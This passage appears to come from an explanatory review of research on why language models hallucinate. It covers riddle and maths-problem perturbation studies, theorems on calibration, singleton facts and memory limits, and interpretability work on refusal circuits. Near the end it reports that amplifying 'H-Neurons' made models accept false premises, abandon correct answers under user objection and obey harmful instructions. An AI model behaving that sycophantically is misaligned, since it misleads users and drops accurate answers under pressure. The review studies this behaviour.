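The study's other test uses pairs of similar scientists. A typical question describes a theoretical physicist with several honours, adds that this person never won the Nobel Prize in Physics, and offers Edward Witten and Albert Einstein. With only the two names in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a low reasoning setting chose wrongly 23.9% of the time. In 61% of those errors, it correctly answered both underlying questions, such as whether Einstein won the prize, when asked them separately. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, its error rate fell to 0.2%, and no model's exceeded 3.4%. The models could compare the candidates when given the facts, but had trouble recalling the deciding fact and applying it in the same step.

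The researchers explain these errors with a model in which a prompt activates several possible interpretations, each weighted by how common it was in training. If the prompt can raise or lower any interpretation's weight by at most a factor of B, then

weight of familiar ÷ weight of supported ≥ (1/B²) × (frequency of familiar ÷ frequency of supported)

Suppose the link between short distances and walking is 20 times as common as the link between car washes and driving there. If B is 3, the prompt can shift the balance by at most a factor of 9, so the familiar interpretation still wins by about 2.2 to 1. The main version of the theorem assumes that the prompt doesn't help the model choose between the two interpretations at all, which is much of what the theorem sets out to explain. The frequencies also couldn't be measured, because the models' training data are not public.

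Riddles allow a cleaner comparison because their published answers are easy to memorize. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so the dates add up without a trick. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 84.9% of the original riddles but only 50.7% of the altered ones. The 100 human participants solved 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered ones.

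Memorization explains at least part of this. When Fascendini and colleagues gave models the first 40% of each riddle, some models could complete up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. But the failure isn't inevitable even without extended reasoning, which none of the models used, since Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped the trick interpretation in most of the altered riddles.

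*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found that models were nearly perfect on most well-known probability paradoxes, but their performance fell by more than 20% on average when a new story disguised the same problem. Several also made the opposite error: they gave "switch", the famous answer to the game-show puzzle with three doors, in an altered version where it was wrong. The weakest models were again those that did not reason in writing first. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) reports that three leading models gave answers that contradicted the text of altered linguistics puzzles. The paper does not settle whether the models had memorized the published solutions or fell back on patterns from widely used languages.

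Written reasoning often helps. On the scientist questions, a higher reasoning setting cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate from 23.9% to 6.2%, although Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose slightly, from 2.5% to 3.1%. But reasoning can also follow surface cues. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) studied models that had learned to reason from a stronger model's output, and found that their choice of strategy correlated with irrelevant words in the problem rather than with its structure. Whether the reasoning began with "Let" or "To" could change its length and accuracy.

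### Probable answers are easier to get right

A model can favour a familiar answer even in a mechanical task with one correct output. R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues showed this in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), which argued that models keep traces of their training as next-word predictors. In one task, models had to decode a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The procedure is the same for any message, but the models decoded probable sentences more accurately than improbable ones.

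A rough formula shows why:

P(answer | prompt) ∝ P(answer) × support from the prompt

Suppose a coded message decodes to "a cup of sea". The model's decoding favours "sea" over "tea" by 9 to 1, but "a cup of tea" is 1,000 times as common in text. The combined odds are 1,000 to 9 in favour of "tea", so the model gets the message wrong 99% of the time. If the message had been "a cup of tea", the same imperfect decoding would almost always have given the right answer. The model has to be nearly certain of each letter to overcome a strong expectation.

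Reasoning reduced this effect but did not remove it. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024) tested OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. The model decoded 92% of the most probable messages and 47% of the least probable, and it generally wrote more tokens when the right output was improbable. The pattern also appeared when o1 had to reverse lists of words, decode Pig Latin or swap words in a sentence.

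### Altered mathematics problems

School mathematics became the best-known test of whether models follow familiar wording. GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 word problems, had been public for years, so newer models might have memorized parts of it. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple created GSM-Symbolic by taking 100 of these problems and writing 50 new versions of each with different names and numbers. All 25 models they tested tended to do worse on the new versions. In a separate test, adding one irrelevant clause cut accuracy by up to 65%. The researchers concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

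The evidence from changed names and numbers was weaker than it seemed. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated that part of the study with 20 of the open models, using a statistical method that allows for some problems being harder than others. Only 8 models showed a significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and a model that multiplies badly will do worse with larger numbers even if it understands the problem. After adjusting for number size, they found that the change was no longer significant in 4 of the 8. For two of the models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, they found no better explanation than reliance on learned patterns.

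The other 12 models showed no significant drop, but the test could easily have missed a small one. With 100 original problems and an accuracy near 80%, the standard error is about 4 percentage points. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Smart and colleagues, 2026) used far more data, from dozens of open models in 15 languages. Accuracy was 3.1 points lower on altered problems than on the originals. The gap was 5.5 points in Russian and 1.7 in English, where it was within the margin of error. More accurate models did not have smaller gaps. The problems in this study derive from GSM-Symbolic, so larger numbers may have contributed to the gap here as well.

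In *MathRobust-LV*, Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025) rewrote 130 harder problems, at secondary-school level, so that, for example, a question about dog walkers became one about book collectors. They left every number and answer unchanged, so number size can't explain the results they got when they tested 34 models.

| Model | Original wording | New wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B | 75.4% | 63.8% |
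| Qwen3-32B | 89.2% | 84.8% |
| Claude Opus | 75.4% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5 | 97.7% | 96.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1% | 96.3% |

GPT-5's drop amounts to one problem in 130. Small models generally lost more, but not consistently, and a few weak models even improved. Kirtane and colleagues also ran open models from 2025 on GSM-Symbolic, including a version whose problems need two more steps. On that version, accuracy fell from 72% to 33% for Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, but stayed at about 91% for Phi-4-reasoning. The longer problems are harder, so this comparison measures the ability to carry out longer reasoning as much as dependence on wording.

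*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) gradually altered the same 100 GSM8K problems in seven ways. The stronger models mostly handled new wording and formatting, but they failed badly on problems with impossible premises, which they should have declined to solve. The models try to solve these problems because they still look like school exercises, which normally have answers, though a general habit of always answering also contributes.

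By 2025, the best models had almost stopped depending on the exact wording of school mathematics problems. The riddles and everyday traps are harder because their familiar pattern points to a specific wrong answer.

### Evidence from inside the models

Almost all of these studies changed a prompt and recorded the answer. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes its evidence as behavioural rather than mechanistic, and Shaib and colleagues also measured only outputs. A template could work through attention heads that respond to a grammatical pattern by making a whole class of answers more likely, much as some heads do for a relation such as "capital".

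Activation patching could test whether a question's grammatical pattern affects the answer. A researcher would run the model on "Where is Paris located?" and "What food do they eat in Paris?", use a probe to find vectors that carry the grammatical pattern, and copy them from the first run into the second. If this made "France" more likely, and vectors from a location question with a different pattern did not, the pattern itself would be responsible.

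The researchers applied three detectors that look for signs of error in internal vectors to Llama 3.1 8B's answers to the scientist questions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the detectors scored between 0.57 and 0.66. On questions for which the model had both relevant facts, the best score was 0.73. These detectors therefore find, at most, weak signs of error when an answer follows the wrong association.

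*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) examined the internal vectors of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, as it solved planning puzzles in which unrelated words replace the usual names of objects and actions. The vectors changed as the model wrote out its reasoning, which the study interprets as the model building an abstract representation of the puzzle. This could help explain why models that reason in writing are less easily misled by surface wording, though the evidence comes from one model and one type of puzzle.

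## Why limited memory and rare facts produce confident errors

A question about someone's birthday leads a model to answer with a date but doesn't determine which date. A model that hasn't stored the right date could still write "I don't know". Two theorems help explain why training favours giving a date anyway. One covers facts that never appear in the training text, and the other covers facts that do appear but that the model has too little memory to store exactly.

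### Writing valid text is harder than recognizing it

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published the current version of their theory in Nature as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They compare writing a text with judging whether a finished text is valid, and prove that a model must write errors if its probabilities don't reliably separate valid texts from invalid ones.

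In the judging test, half of the texts are valid ones from the training distribution, which they assume to be free of errors. The other half are errors, picked evenly from all plausible ones. Any language model can take this test, because it gives every text a probability. The rule is to accept a text as valid if its probability is above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. If V is the number of valid texts, then

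error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's own output that is false, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is.

To see where the factor of 2 comes from, suppose that 30% of the training text consists of valid texts to which the model gives a probability of 1/E or less. The classifier rejects all of them, which adds 15 percentage points to its misclassification rate, since valid texts are half of the test. If the model is well calibrated, about 30% of what it writes also has a probability this low. Very little of that output can be valid, because the probabilities of V texts, each at most 1/E, add up to at most V/E. The rest must be errors, and their share of the model's output is about twice the 15 points.

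The classifier can also go wrong by accepting an error. Each possible error makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but the model writes each accepted error with a probability above 1/E, which is more than twice that share.

The inequality is nearly tight for a birthday the model never saw in training. Suppose the model has no information about the person and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the classifier accepts a date only if its probability is above 1/364. It therefore rejects every date, including the right one. Valid examples make up half the test, so its misclassification rate is 50%. With V = 1 and δ = 0, the theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

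The calibration term, δ, is the difference between the share of the training text that has a probability above 1/E under the model and the share of the model's own output that does. Suppose these shares are 50% and 40%. Slightly raising the probability of everything above the limit would then lower the loss, and Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the loss under such a change. Pretraining moves the weights towards a point where slopes like this one are zero, so a base model should have a small δ.

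This is a weak form of calibration, which even a model that gives all texts the same probability satisfies. A model that always writes "I don't know" isn't calibrated in this sense. If the training text abstains on 5% of questions, that model's δ is 95%, and the theorem then allows an error rate of zero. But a large δ doesn't show that a model is truthful, since a model that always gave the same wrong date would also have one.

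Putting more abstentions into the training text would not necessarily solve the problem. If the text answers 95% of birthday questions, a calibrated model has to answer about 95% of them too, including some about people it has never read about. A model that abstained for all such people and no one else would make no errors, but its δ would be roughly as large as their share of the questions, and pretraining tends to reduce δ.

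The inequality holds regardless of why a text is hard to judge. Older models predicted each word from only the previous two, so after "She lost it and was completely out of" they had only "out of" as a basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". Kalai and colleagues prove that such a model is wrong at least half the time if "He" and "She" are equally common. They also attribute DeepSeek-V3's miscounting of the Ds in DEEPSEEK to a poor model rather than a missing fact. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which hide the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spells the word out first and counts correctly.

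### What facts seen once reveal about facts never seen

We can estimate how much is missing from a corpus by counting the facts it mentions exactly once. Alan Turing found this method, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Statisticians call it the Good–Turing estimate.

Suppose a collection contains ten mentions of birthdays: four of Albert Einstein's, three of Marie Curie's, and one for each of three other people. If we remove one mention at random, there is a 30% chance that none of the other nine is about the same person. The next mention we find is much like the one we removed, so the chance that it is about someone new is also about 30%.

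That 30% is the singleton rate, the number of people mentioned exactly once divided by the total number of mentions. It differs from the share of people who are singletons, which is three in five here. The best-known summary of the result says that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong. In the theorem, that 20% is a share of training examples, not of distinct facts.

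Kalai and colleagues combine this estimate with the validity theorem for what they call arbitrary facts. They assume that each question has one right answer, picked at random from the possible answers, so no answer helps to predict another. They also assume that each answer can be written in only one way, and that the training text contains no errors, though it sometimes has "I don't know" in place of an answer. Finally, they assume that questions about each person are as common from users as in the training text.

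The proof uses a neat trick. An answer that never appeared can't have influenced training, so we may imagine that somebody draws it by lot after training has ended. Whichever dates the classifier accepts for an unseen person, it will then misjudge half of the test on average. Twice the misclassification rate is therefore about as large as the share of questions that are new, which the singleton rate estimates. With a probability of at least 99%,

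error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and E is now the number of wrong answers to a question. The 2 is the number of valid responses, the right answer and an abstention. The term with N accounts for chance variation in which facts the training text includes.

The table applies this to birthdays (E = 364) with a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration.

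| Training examples | 2/E | Term with N | Lower bound on the error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 90.3% | none |
| 1 million | 0.5% | 11.8% | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 0.5% | 1.5% | 18.0% |

With 10,000 examples, the formula gives a bound of about −71%, which is uninformative, and even a singleton rate of 90% would not make it positive. At a rate of 20%, the bound becomes informative at roughly 330,000 examples. These must all be examples of one kind of fact, such as birthdays, so a small or specialized collection may well have too few. The constants come from a proof that has to hold for any distribution of questions, so a real model could make many errors even where the theorem guarantees none.

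Under the theorem, models need not err on facts they have seen once. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated learner that memorizes every birthday in its training text, including those mentioned once. For everyone else, it abstains as often as the text does and otherwise guesses a date uniformly at random. With 100 million examples and a singleton rate of 20%, its error rate is at most 20.1%, just above the lower bound of 18.0%. All of its errors concern people who never appeared in the text, and the singletons serve only to estimate how many such people there are.

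The theory fits the observation that models rarely get capital cities wrong. Nearly every capital appears many times in training text, so the singleton rate for capitals is close to zero. Kalai and colleagues also report that an empirical study by Miranda Muqing Miao and Michael Kearns largely corroborates the link between hallucinations, singletons and calibration.

But real models do not memorize every birthday they see once. In the Hubble experiments, models needed many repetitions before they could recall a detail from a name alone. A fact can be in the training text without being fully stored in the weights, and the other theorem applies to such facts.

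### How a limited memory mixes falsehoods with facts

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, remove the problem of unseen facts by assuming that every true claim appeared in training and every other claim is false. A model then only needs to recognize the claims it has seen. They also assume that the facts follow no pattern and make up a tiny share of all plausible claims.

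Computer scientists have studied this task since 1970, when Burton Bloom described a compact way to check whether an item belongs to a set. His method, now called a Bloom filter, accepts every item in the set but also a few that don't belong. Allowing these mistakes lets it use much less memory than a full list.

We can work out the price with a thought experiment. Imagine a long numbered list of random rules, each of which accepts a share q of all claims. A given rule accepts one particular fact with probability q, and all n facts with probability qⁿ. We would have to try about (1/q)ⁿ rules to find one that accepts every fact. Writing down that rule's number takes n × log₂(1/q) bits, so

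memory per fact = log₂(1/q) bits

The rule we found still accepts a fraction q of the false claims. Guo and Li prove that no method can do better in the limit as facts become vanishingly rare among claims.

At 5 bits per fact, q is 1/32, so the model can't distinguish about 11 of the 364 wrong dates for a person's birthday from the right one. If it picked among these 12 dates at random, it would be right about 8% of the time. At 10 bits, fewer than one wrong date in a thousand would be indistinguishable from the right one, or about 0.4 per person. These figures are approximate because the formula ignores that everyone has only one birthday.

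Guo and Li also consider a model that gives each claim a confidence x between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. They score it by log-loss, which is −ln x for a fact and −ln(1 − x) for a false claim. They prove that one strategy is best for a given amount of memory. It assigns the same high confidence to every fact and to a share q of false claims, and 0 to all other false claims. Memory per fact is again log₂(1/q).

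No false claim gets a middling confidence, because that would add loss without saving any memory. If the model can distinguish a false claim from the facts at all, it should give that claim a confidence of 0, which adds no loss. If it can't, it has to give the claim the same confidence as the facts.

The memory limit explains why some falsehoods look the same as facts, but the confidence the model assigns to both also depends on how heavily training weighs facts against false claims. If facts as a group count as much as false claims as a group, the loss is lowest when this confidence, x, equals 1/(1 + q), which is 97% when q is 1/32. If each of the 364 wrong dates counted as much as the right one, the best value would be about 8%, which is how often a date that looks the same as a fact would be right.

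A stricter threshold for answering can't separate claims that have the same score. It either lets through the facts and their false doubles or blocks both. A model could use the same memory differently, by forgetting some facts in order to reject more falsehoods. For yes-or-no decisions that miss a share f of the facts, the theorem gives

memory per fact = (1 − f) log₂[(1 − f)/q] + f log₂[f/(1 − q)]

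With f = 0, this is the earlier formula. With 5 bits and f = 1/2, q falls from 1 in 32 to about 1 in 4,100. So giving up half of the facts removes most of the false claims, if facts are rare enough for the formula to apply. Removing all of them would take memory that grows without limit as the number of plausible claims grows, unless the model rejects everything. Guo and Li conclude that there is no "reverse Bloom filter", which would forget some facts but never accept a falsehood.

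### Random strings, invented IDs and book numbers

Guo and Li tested the prediction by training two-layer transformers to recognize 15,145 random strings of 15 letters, which served as facts. The networks had between 8,767 and 33,085 parameters. Each of the 30,000 training rounds included all the facts and an equal number of new random strings, which served as false claims.

As predicted, some false strings received the same high scores as the facts. The networks used about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for the errors they made. In one run that weighted facts and false claims equally, the scores carried 1.81 bits per fact, compared with a minimum of 1.61. The networks had very little memory. At 1.61 bits, q is about a third, so a false string in this experiment was far more likely to pass than a wrong birthday is at 5 bits.

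Giving facts more weight in training made the networks recognize more of them but also accept more falsehoods. With little weight on facts, the scores of both facts and falsehoods spread out instead of gathering at one value, which Guo and Li attribute to the design of the network. The match also got worse when facts were more common. When they made up 30% of all possible strings, the networks used 40% to 45% more information than the minimum.

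In a second experiment, Guo and Li used Qwen3.5-2B, a model already trained on ordinary text, and trained small adapters for it to recognize 10,000 facts. These were either invented 13-digit IDs or real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. The false ISBNs had the opening digits of real ones and a correct check digit, so the model could not reject them for being malformed.

Across 12 runs, the adapters were 14% to 22% above the minimum. They did no better on real ISBNs than on invented IDs. Pretraining made the model learn faster but did not noticeably improve the trade-off between memory and errors, as one would expect if knowing what an ISBN looks like doesn't help to tell which ones exist. In one ISBN run, the scores carried 3.44 bits per fact. By the formula, even a perfectly efficient model with that many bits per fact would accept about 9% of the false numbers.

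These experiments support the theorem for the task it describes, but language models are trained on a different task. The researchers labelled every string as true or false, while pretraining gives a model only text to predict. A simple calculation suggests that next-token prediction would still leave nearly the same number of candidates. If the weights hold 5 of a birthday's 8.5 bits, the remaining 3.5 bits correspond to a choice among about 11 dates. The model would give each date a probability of around 9%, rather than the 97% in the example with equal weights. The answer looks confident because the software prints only one date.

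Guo and Li cite Pan and colleagues (2025), who trained models on 400,000 invented profiles. The largest model, with about 253 million parameters, was correct on only 40% of the people who appeared four times in the training data, and a model with 7.2 million parameters was wrong on almost all of them. Both wrote grammatical profiles containing false details, just as models short of memory kept their sentence templates and lost facts about individuals.

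### What abstention can repair

The two theorems describe different failures, and the same remedy does not work equally well for both.

| | Fact never seen | Fact seen but stored imperfectly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the error | A calibrated model answers about as often as its training text does | Some falsehoods look the same as the fact |
| Effect of more memory | None | Fewer falsehoods pass |
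| Effect of abstaining | Removes the errors and loses only lucky guesses | Removes errors together with right answers |

Abstaining on a birthday that never appeared in training gives up almost no correct answers, since a guess would be right once in 365 times. A model that abstained on every unseen person and answered for everyone else would no longer be calibrated as measured by δ, but it would be far more useful.

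Choosing whether to answer or abstain is harder when a birthday is stored in 5 bits. The model can narrow 365 dates down to about 12, which is real knowledge but not enough for a reliable answer. If it abstains, it gives up about a 1 in 12 chance of being right. If many facts are stored this way and their scores match those of false claims, a cautious policy will also stop the model from answering questions it would have got right.

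Limited memory also restricts how well a model can abstain on unseen facts, which seems like the easy case. To abstain on exactly the people missing from its training text, a model has to store which people were in it, and this is again the task of recognizing members of a set. By the same formula, at 5 bits per name, it would mistake about one unseen name in 32 for one it had seen. Storing whether a name appeared should still take less memory than storing the details of a person's life.

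DeepSeek-V3's three guesses at Adam Kalai's birthday could have come from either kind of failure, and three answers are too few to tell which. Asking the question a thousand times could settle it. If the weights hold nothing about the date, the model should give the correct date no more often than it gives that same date for other people whose birthdays aren't stored. If the weights hold a few bits about it, the model should give the correct date, along with a limited group of wrong ones, noticeably more often.

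### How far the theorems reach

Both theorems give their sharpest results for facts that nothing else predicts, but few facts are that arbitrary. A person's name may hint at their country of birth, and their career at the decade. A model that uses such hints will do better than chance, so its error rate can be lower than the bound for arbitrary facts. The basic inequality relating judging to writing still holds, because it doesn't assume the facts are random, but the bound it gives then depends on a misclassification rate that has to be measured.

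The singleton account doesn't easily explain why models have often invented references to books and articles. Authors, publishers and libraries all list publications, so most of them should appear more than once in the training text. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that a lower bound doesn't rule out other errors, and suggest that a neural network simply stores titles less well than a database. The memory theorem offers a more specific explanation. Guo and Li include bibliographic entries among the facts for which a model probably has very little room, so the weights may not keep an article's title, year and authors even if the training text mentions it five times.

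Another objection is that people use finished assistants, not base models. The calibration argument applies to base models, and developers can deliberately break calibration after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that would never hallucinate because it looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise writes "I don't know". They also argue that hallucinations are not inevitable, since models can abstain. In their view, hallucinations persist because of later training and because grading rewards guesses.

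The memory theorem applies to any decision a model makes from its weights alone, whatever the stage of training. Post-training can therefore shift the tradeoff between forgetting facts and accepting falsehoods but cannot remove it. It can also give certain facts more memory, so Guo and Li see a use for additional training on unstructured facts. If the weights are already full, those facts would have to displace other stored information.

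If a chatbot searches the web or receives a document, it can use facts that aren't stored in its weights, which avoids the memory limit. Guo and Li give this as the reason retrieval reduces hallucinations. Retrieval also helps the model with facts that were not in its training data, as long as somebody has published them. Kalai and colleagues caution that search does not fix errors such as miscounting letters in DEEPSEEK, and that it may not return a clear answer. The model must then either guess or abstain, as it would without search.

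### Claims that hallucination is inevitable

In 2024 Ziwei Xu and colleagues published a proof of a much broader claim, that every language model will hallucinate on infinitely many inputs, whatever its design and training data. Sourav Banerjee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion that year, based on the fact that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop (the halting problem).

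Xu and colleagues use a diagonal argument, a method from the theory of computation. In outline, they number all possible question-answering programs and all possible questions. They then define the right answers so that the answer to question 1 differs from program 1's, the answer to question 2 differs from those of programs 1 and 2, and so on. Program 50 is wrong on question 50 and every later one. Every language model is a computer program, so it has a number on the list and is wrong on infinitely many questions.

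Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept this result and prove a slightly stronger version. They object to the practical conclusions others have drawn from it, such as a news article's claim that hallucinations "can't be stopped". Even an infinite set of questions can be extremely unlikely to come up. If users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, and each later question half as often as the one before, then a model that fails on every question after the twentieth is wrong on about one question in a million.

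They also prove that, for any ground truth and any distribution of questions, enough correct training data can make the probability of a hallucination arbitrarily small. Their proof uses a program that memorizes every question in its training data with its answer and returns an empty text for anything else, so it would make a poor chatbot. As the training data grow, the program is less likely to get a question it hasn't seen, and so less likely to make an error.

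The weak point of Suzuki and colleagues' argument is the amount of data it requires. There are about 4 × 10²⁸ different strings of 20 characters using only 26 letters and a space, while DeepSeek-V3 trained on about 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens. They concede that the requirement can be huge, and show that no method avoids it without assuming something about language or the world. They say they aim only to show that the diagonal argument can't be what causes practical failures, so if a chatbot hallucinates too often, the fault lies with its data or its algorithm. That part of their case is convincing, since the diagonal argument relies on a truth that nobody could compute and that has nothing to do with facts such as birthdays.

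Kalai and colleagues cite work by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, and by Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues, on models that go beyond their training examples. For broad classes of languages, such a model either produces some invalid text or fails to produce the full range of valid text. This restricts how a model can generate new sentences, but it doesn't force the model to answer a factual question when it could decline.

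Suzuki and colleagues' guarantee is compatible with the singleton bound, because their memorizing program can fail only on questions it has not seen, and the singleton rate estimates how often those come up. For a fixed distribution of questions, that rate falls towards zero as the training data grow, and the lower bound on errors falls with it. For birthdays, however, the available text runs out before the rate gets close to zero, because many people's dates of birth appear in no public document.

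## What happens inside a model when it answers without knowing

When an assistant lacks a fact, it sometimes declines to answer and sometimes guesses. Researchers have found signals inside models that affect which it does, and signs that an answer is false. But many of these signals seem to track how familiar the question is, which often but not always matches whether the answer is right.

### Declining by default

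*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) gives the most detailed account of how a model declines to answer. It examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. One test used the name Michael Batkin, which is unfamiliar to the model. Given only the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model produced "Pickleball". When the researchers asked the assistant which sport he plays, the response was an apology and a statement that it could find no definitive record of him.

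To trace the apology, the researchers built a replacement model, in which 30 million features, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder, stand in for the neurons of Haiku's MLP layers. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to other features and to the first word of the reply. Because the replacement model only approximates Haiku, they treated the result as a hypothesis and tested it by strengthening or weakening the same features in Haiku itself.

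The model's sports features make the names of sports more likely in the reply, while its "can't answer" features make an apology more likely. Almost any conversation with the assistant activates the "can't answer" features, so they are on by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model writes "Basketball".

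This can go wrong when the model recognizes a name only weakly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that being in a conversation sets the "can't answer" signal to 3, an unfamiliar name adds 2, and the model declines whenever the signal is above 2. Batkin's name raises the signal to 5, so the model declines. Jordan's name subtracts 6, which switches the signal off. A weakly recognized name might subtract 1.5. The signal then drops to 1.5, and the model answers whether or not its weights contain the fact.

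The interventions mostly worked as this account predicts. When Lindsey and colleagues turned up the "known answer" features, Haiku named a seemingly random sport for Batkin, in one case chess. When they turned the same features down, it sometimes answered the Jordan question with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make it decline the Jordan question. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, which the researchers take as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism.

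### A familiar name with a missing fact

Lindsey and colleagues then looked at an error that Haiku made without any intervention. When they asked Haiku for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. It declined to name a paper when they asked for one by Josh Batson, a member of their team.

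Several of the "known" features from the Jordan question were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. Turning them down far enough made Haiku decline, and turning them up in the Batson question made it invent a paper. So the error seems to happen because recognizing Karpathy's name was enough to switch off the default, even though Haiku could not recall the title of a paper by him.

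DeepSeek-V3's guesses at Adam Kalai's birthday could have the same cause. His name appears on many research papers, most of which give no date of birth, so the model might recognize the name without having the date. But nobody has traced this in DeepSeek-V3, and the model may not have such a circuit.

The evidence from Haiku comes from a handful of prompts that the researchers chose because the method worked on them. They report that it gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The replacement model also takes Haiku's attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why an attention head attended to a particular word. One Karpathy prompt can show that this kind of error exists, but not what share of hallucinations are errors of this kind.

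The signal for declining to answer also responds to things other than missing knowledge. In an example from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, "I don't know" features became more active when the model role-played a preschool child, although it would normally have known the answer.

### Recognition and refusal in other models

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) had already reported similar features in Google's Gemma 2. It used sparse autoencoders to identify "known" directions, which become active for athletes or films the model can recall facts about, and "unknown" directions, which become active for those it can't. The steering results resemble those from Haiku. Adding an "unknown" direction made the model decline questions about people it knew, and adding a "known" direction made it invent details about people it didn't.

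Not all models decline by default, though. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) asked a panel of models about people of varying prominence. Some models often declined when a person was obscure, while others always produced a confident-looking biography.

A model may also decline to answer for reasons that have little to do with what it has stored. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) put 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B. The model declined 147, all about events after its training data ended. It declined none of the 153 obscure questions about earlier events, such as who won Best Actor at the 1968 Academy Awards, and got about two thirds of them wrong. The mention of a recent year seems to have mattered more than whether the model had the answer. But a probe on the model's vectors predicted refusals 7.4 percentage points better than the best prediction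 from the question alone, so the question's wording doesn't fully explain them.

Kazei also steered the model by pushing its vectors along this direction. Pushing one way turned most wrong answers into the opening words of a refusal, but only about a third of these became real refusals. Making the model start with those words, without changing its vectors, worked equally well. Pushing the opposite way turned most refusals into wrong answers and left correct answers intact. The direction therefore controls how a reply begins rather than which facts the model can recall.

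A model can represent that a name is unfamiliar without declining to answer. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) used questions about invented places, such as the capital of "Norlandia". One direction in the model's vectors separated invented places from real ones perfectly, but it made refusal words less likely. A much larger part of the vector pushed the model to repeat the start of the invented name.

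### H-Neurons

In December 2025, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, reported that a tiny share of a model's neurons can predict its hallucinations. They asked six models trivia questions from a collection called TriviaQA, ten times each. For each model they kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without ever declining. They then measured each neuron's share of its layer's output at the words of the answer:

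contribution = length of the vector the neuron adds / length of the layer's whole output

They trained a classifier on these numbers to recognize false answers, with a penalty that set most neurons' classifier weights to zero. They named the neurons with positive weights H-Neurons, for "hallucination". Gemma 3 4B has 348,160 MLP neurons, and the selected 0.01% is about 35 of them.

The table shows how often the classifier was right on new answers, half of which were false. The figures in brackets are for classifiers built on the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

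| Model | Share of neurons | TriviaQA | Biomedical questions | Questions about invented things |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 0.035% | 78% (62%) | 76% (59%) | 91% (81%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.010% | 77% (62%) | 71% (56%) | 72% (57%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.018% | 84% (65%) | 72% (62%) | 96% (58%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.002% | 70% (56%) | 66% (53%) | 43% (51%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001% | 83% (68%) | 74% (67%) | 97% (70%) |

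H-Neurons carry information about errors, but so do random neurons, which suggests that the signal is widespread. The classifier for Llama 3.1 8B did worse than guessing on invented things.

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the H-Neurons' activations by factors between 0 and 3. With higher factors, the models were generally more compliant. They more often accepted false premises, such as a cat having feathers, followed misleading text in the prompt, gave up correct answers when a user objected, and obeyed harmful instructions. The trend was not always steady; in Gemma 3 4B, for example, giving in to objections first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode a general tendency to comply, and that hallucination is one result of it. These four tests don't measure whether turning the neurons down makes ordinary factual answers more accurate, and the researchers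 say that simply suppressing the neurons is not enough to control hallucination.

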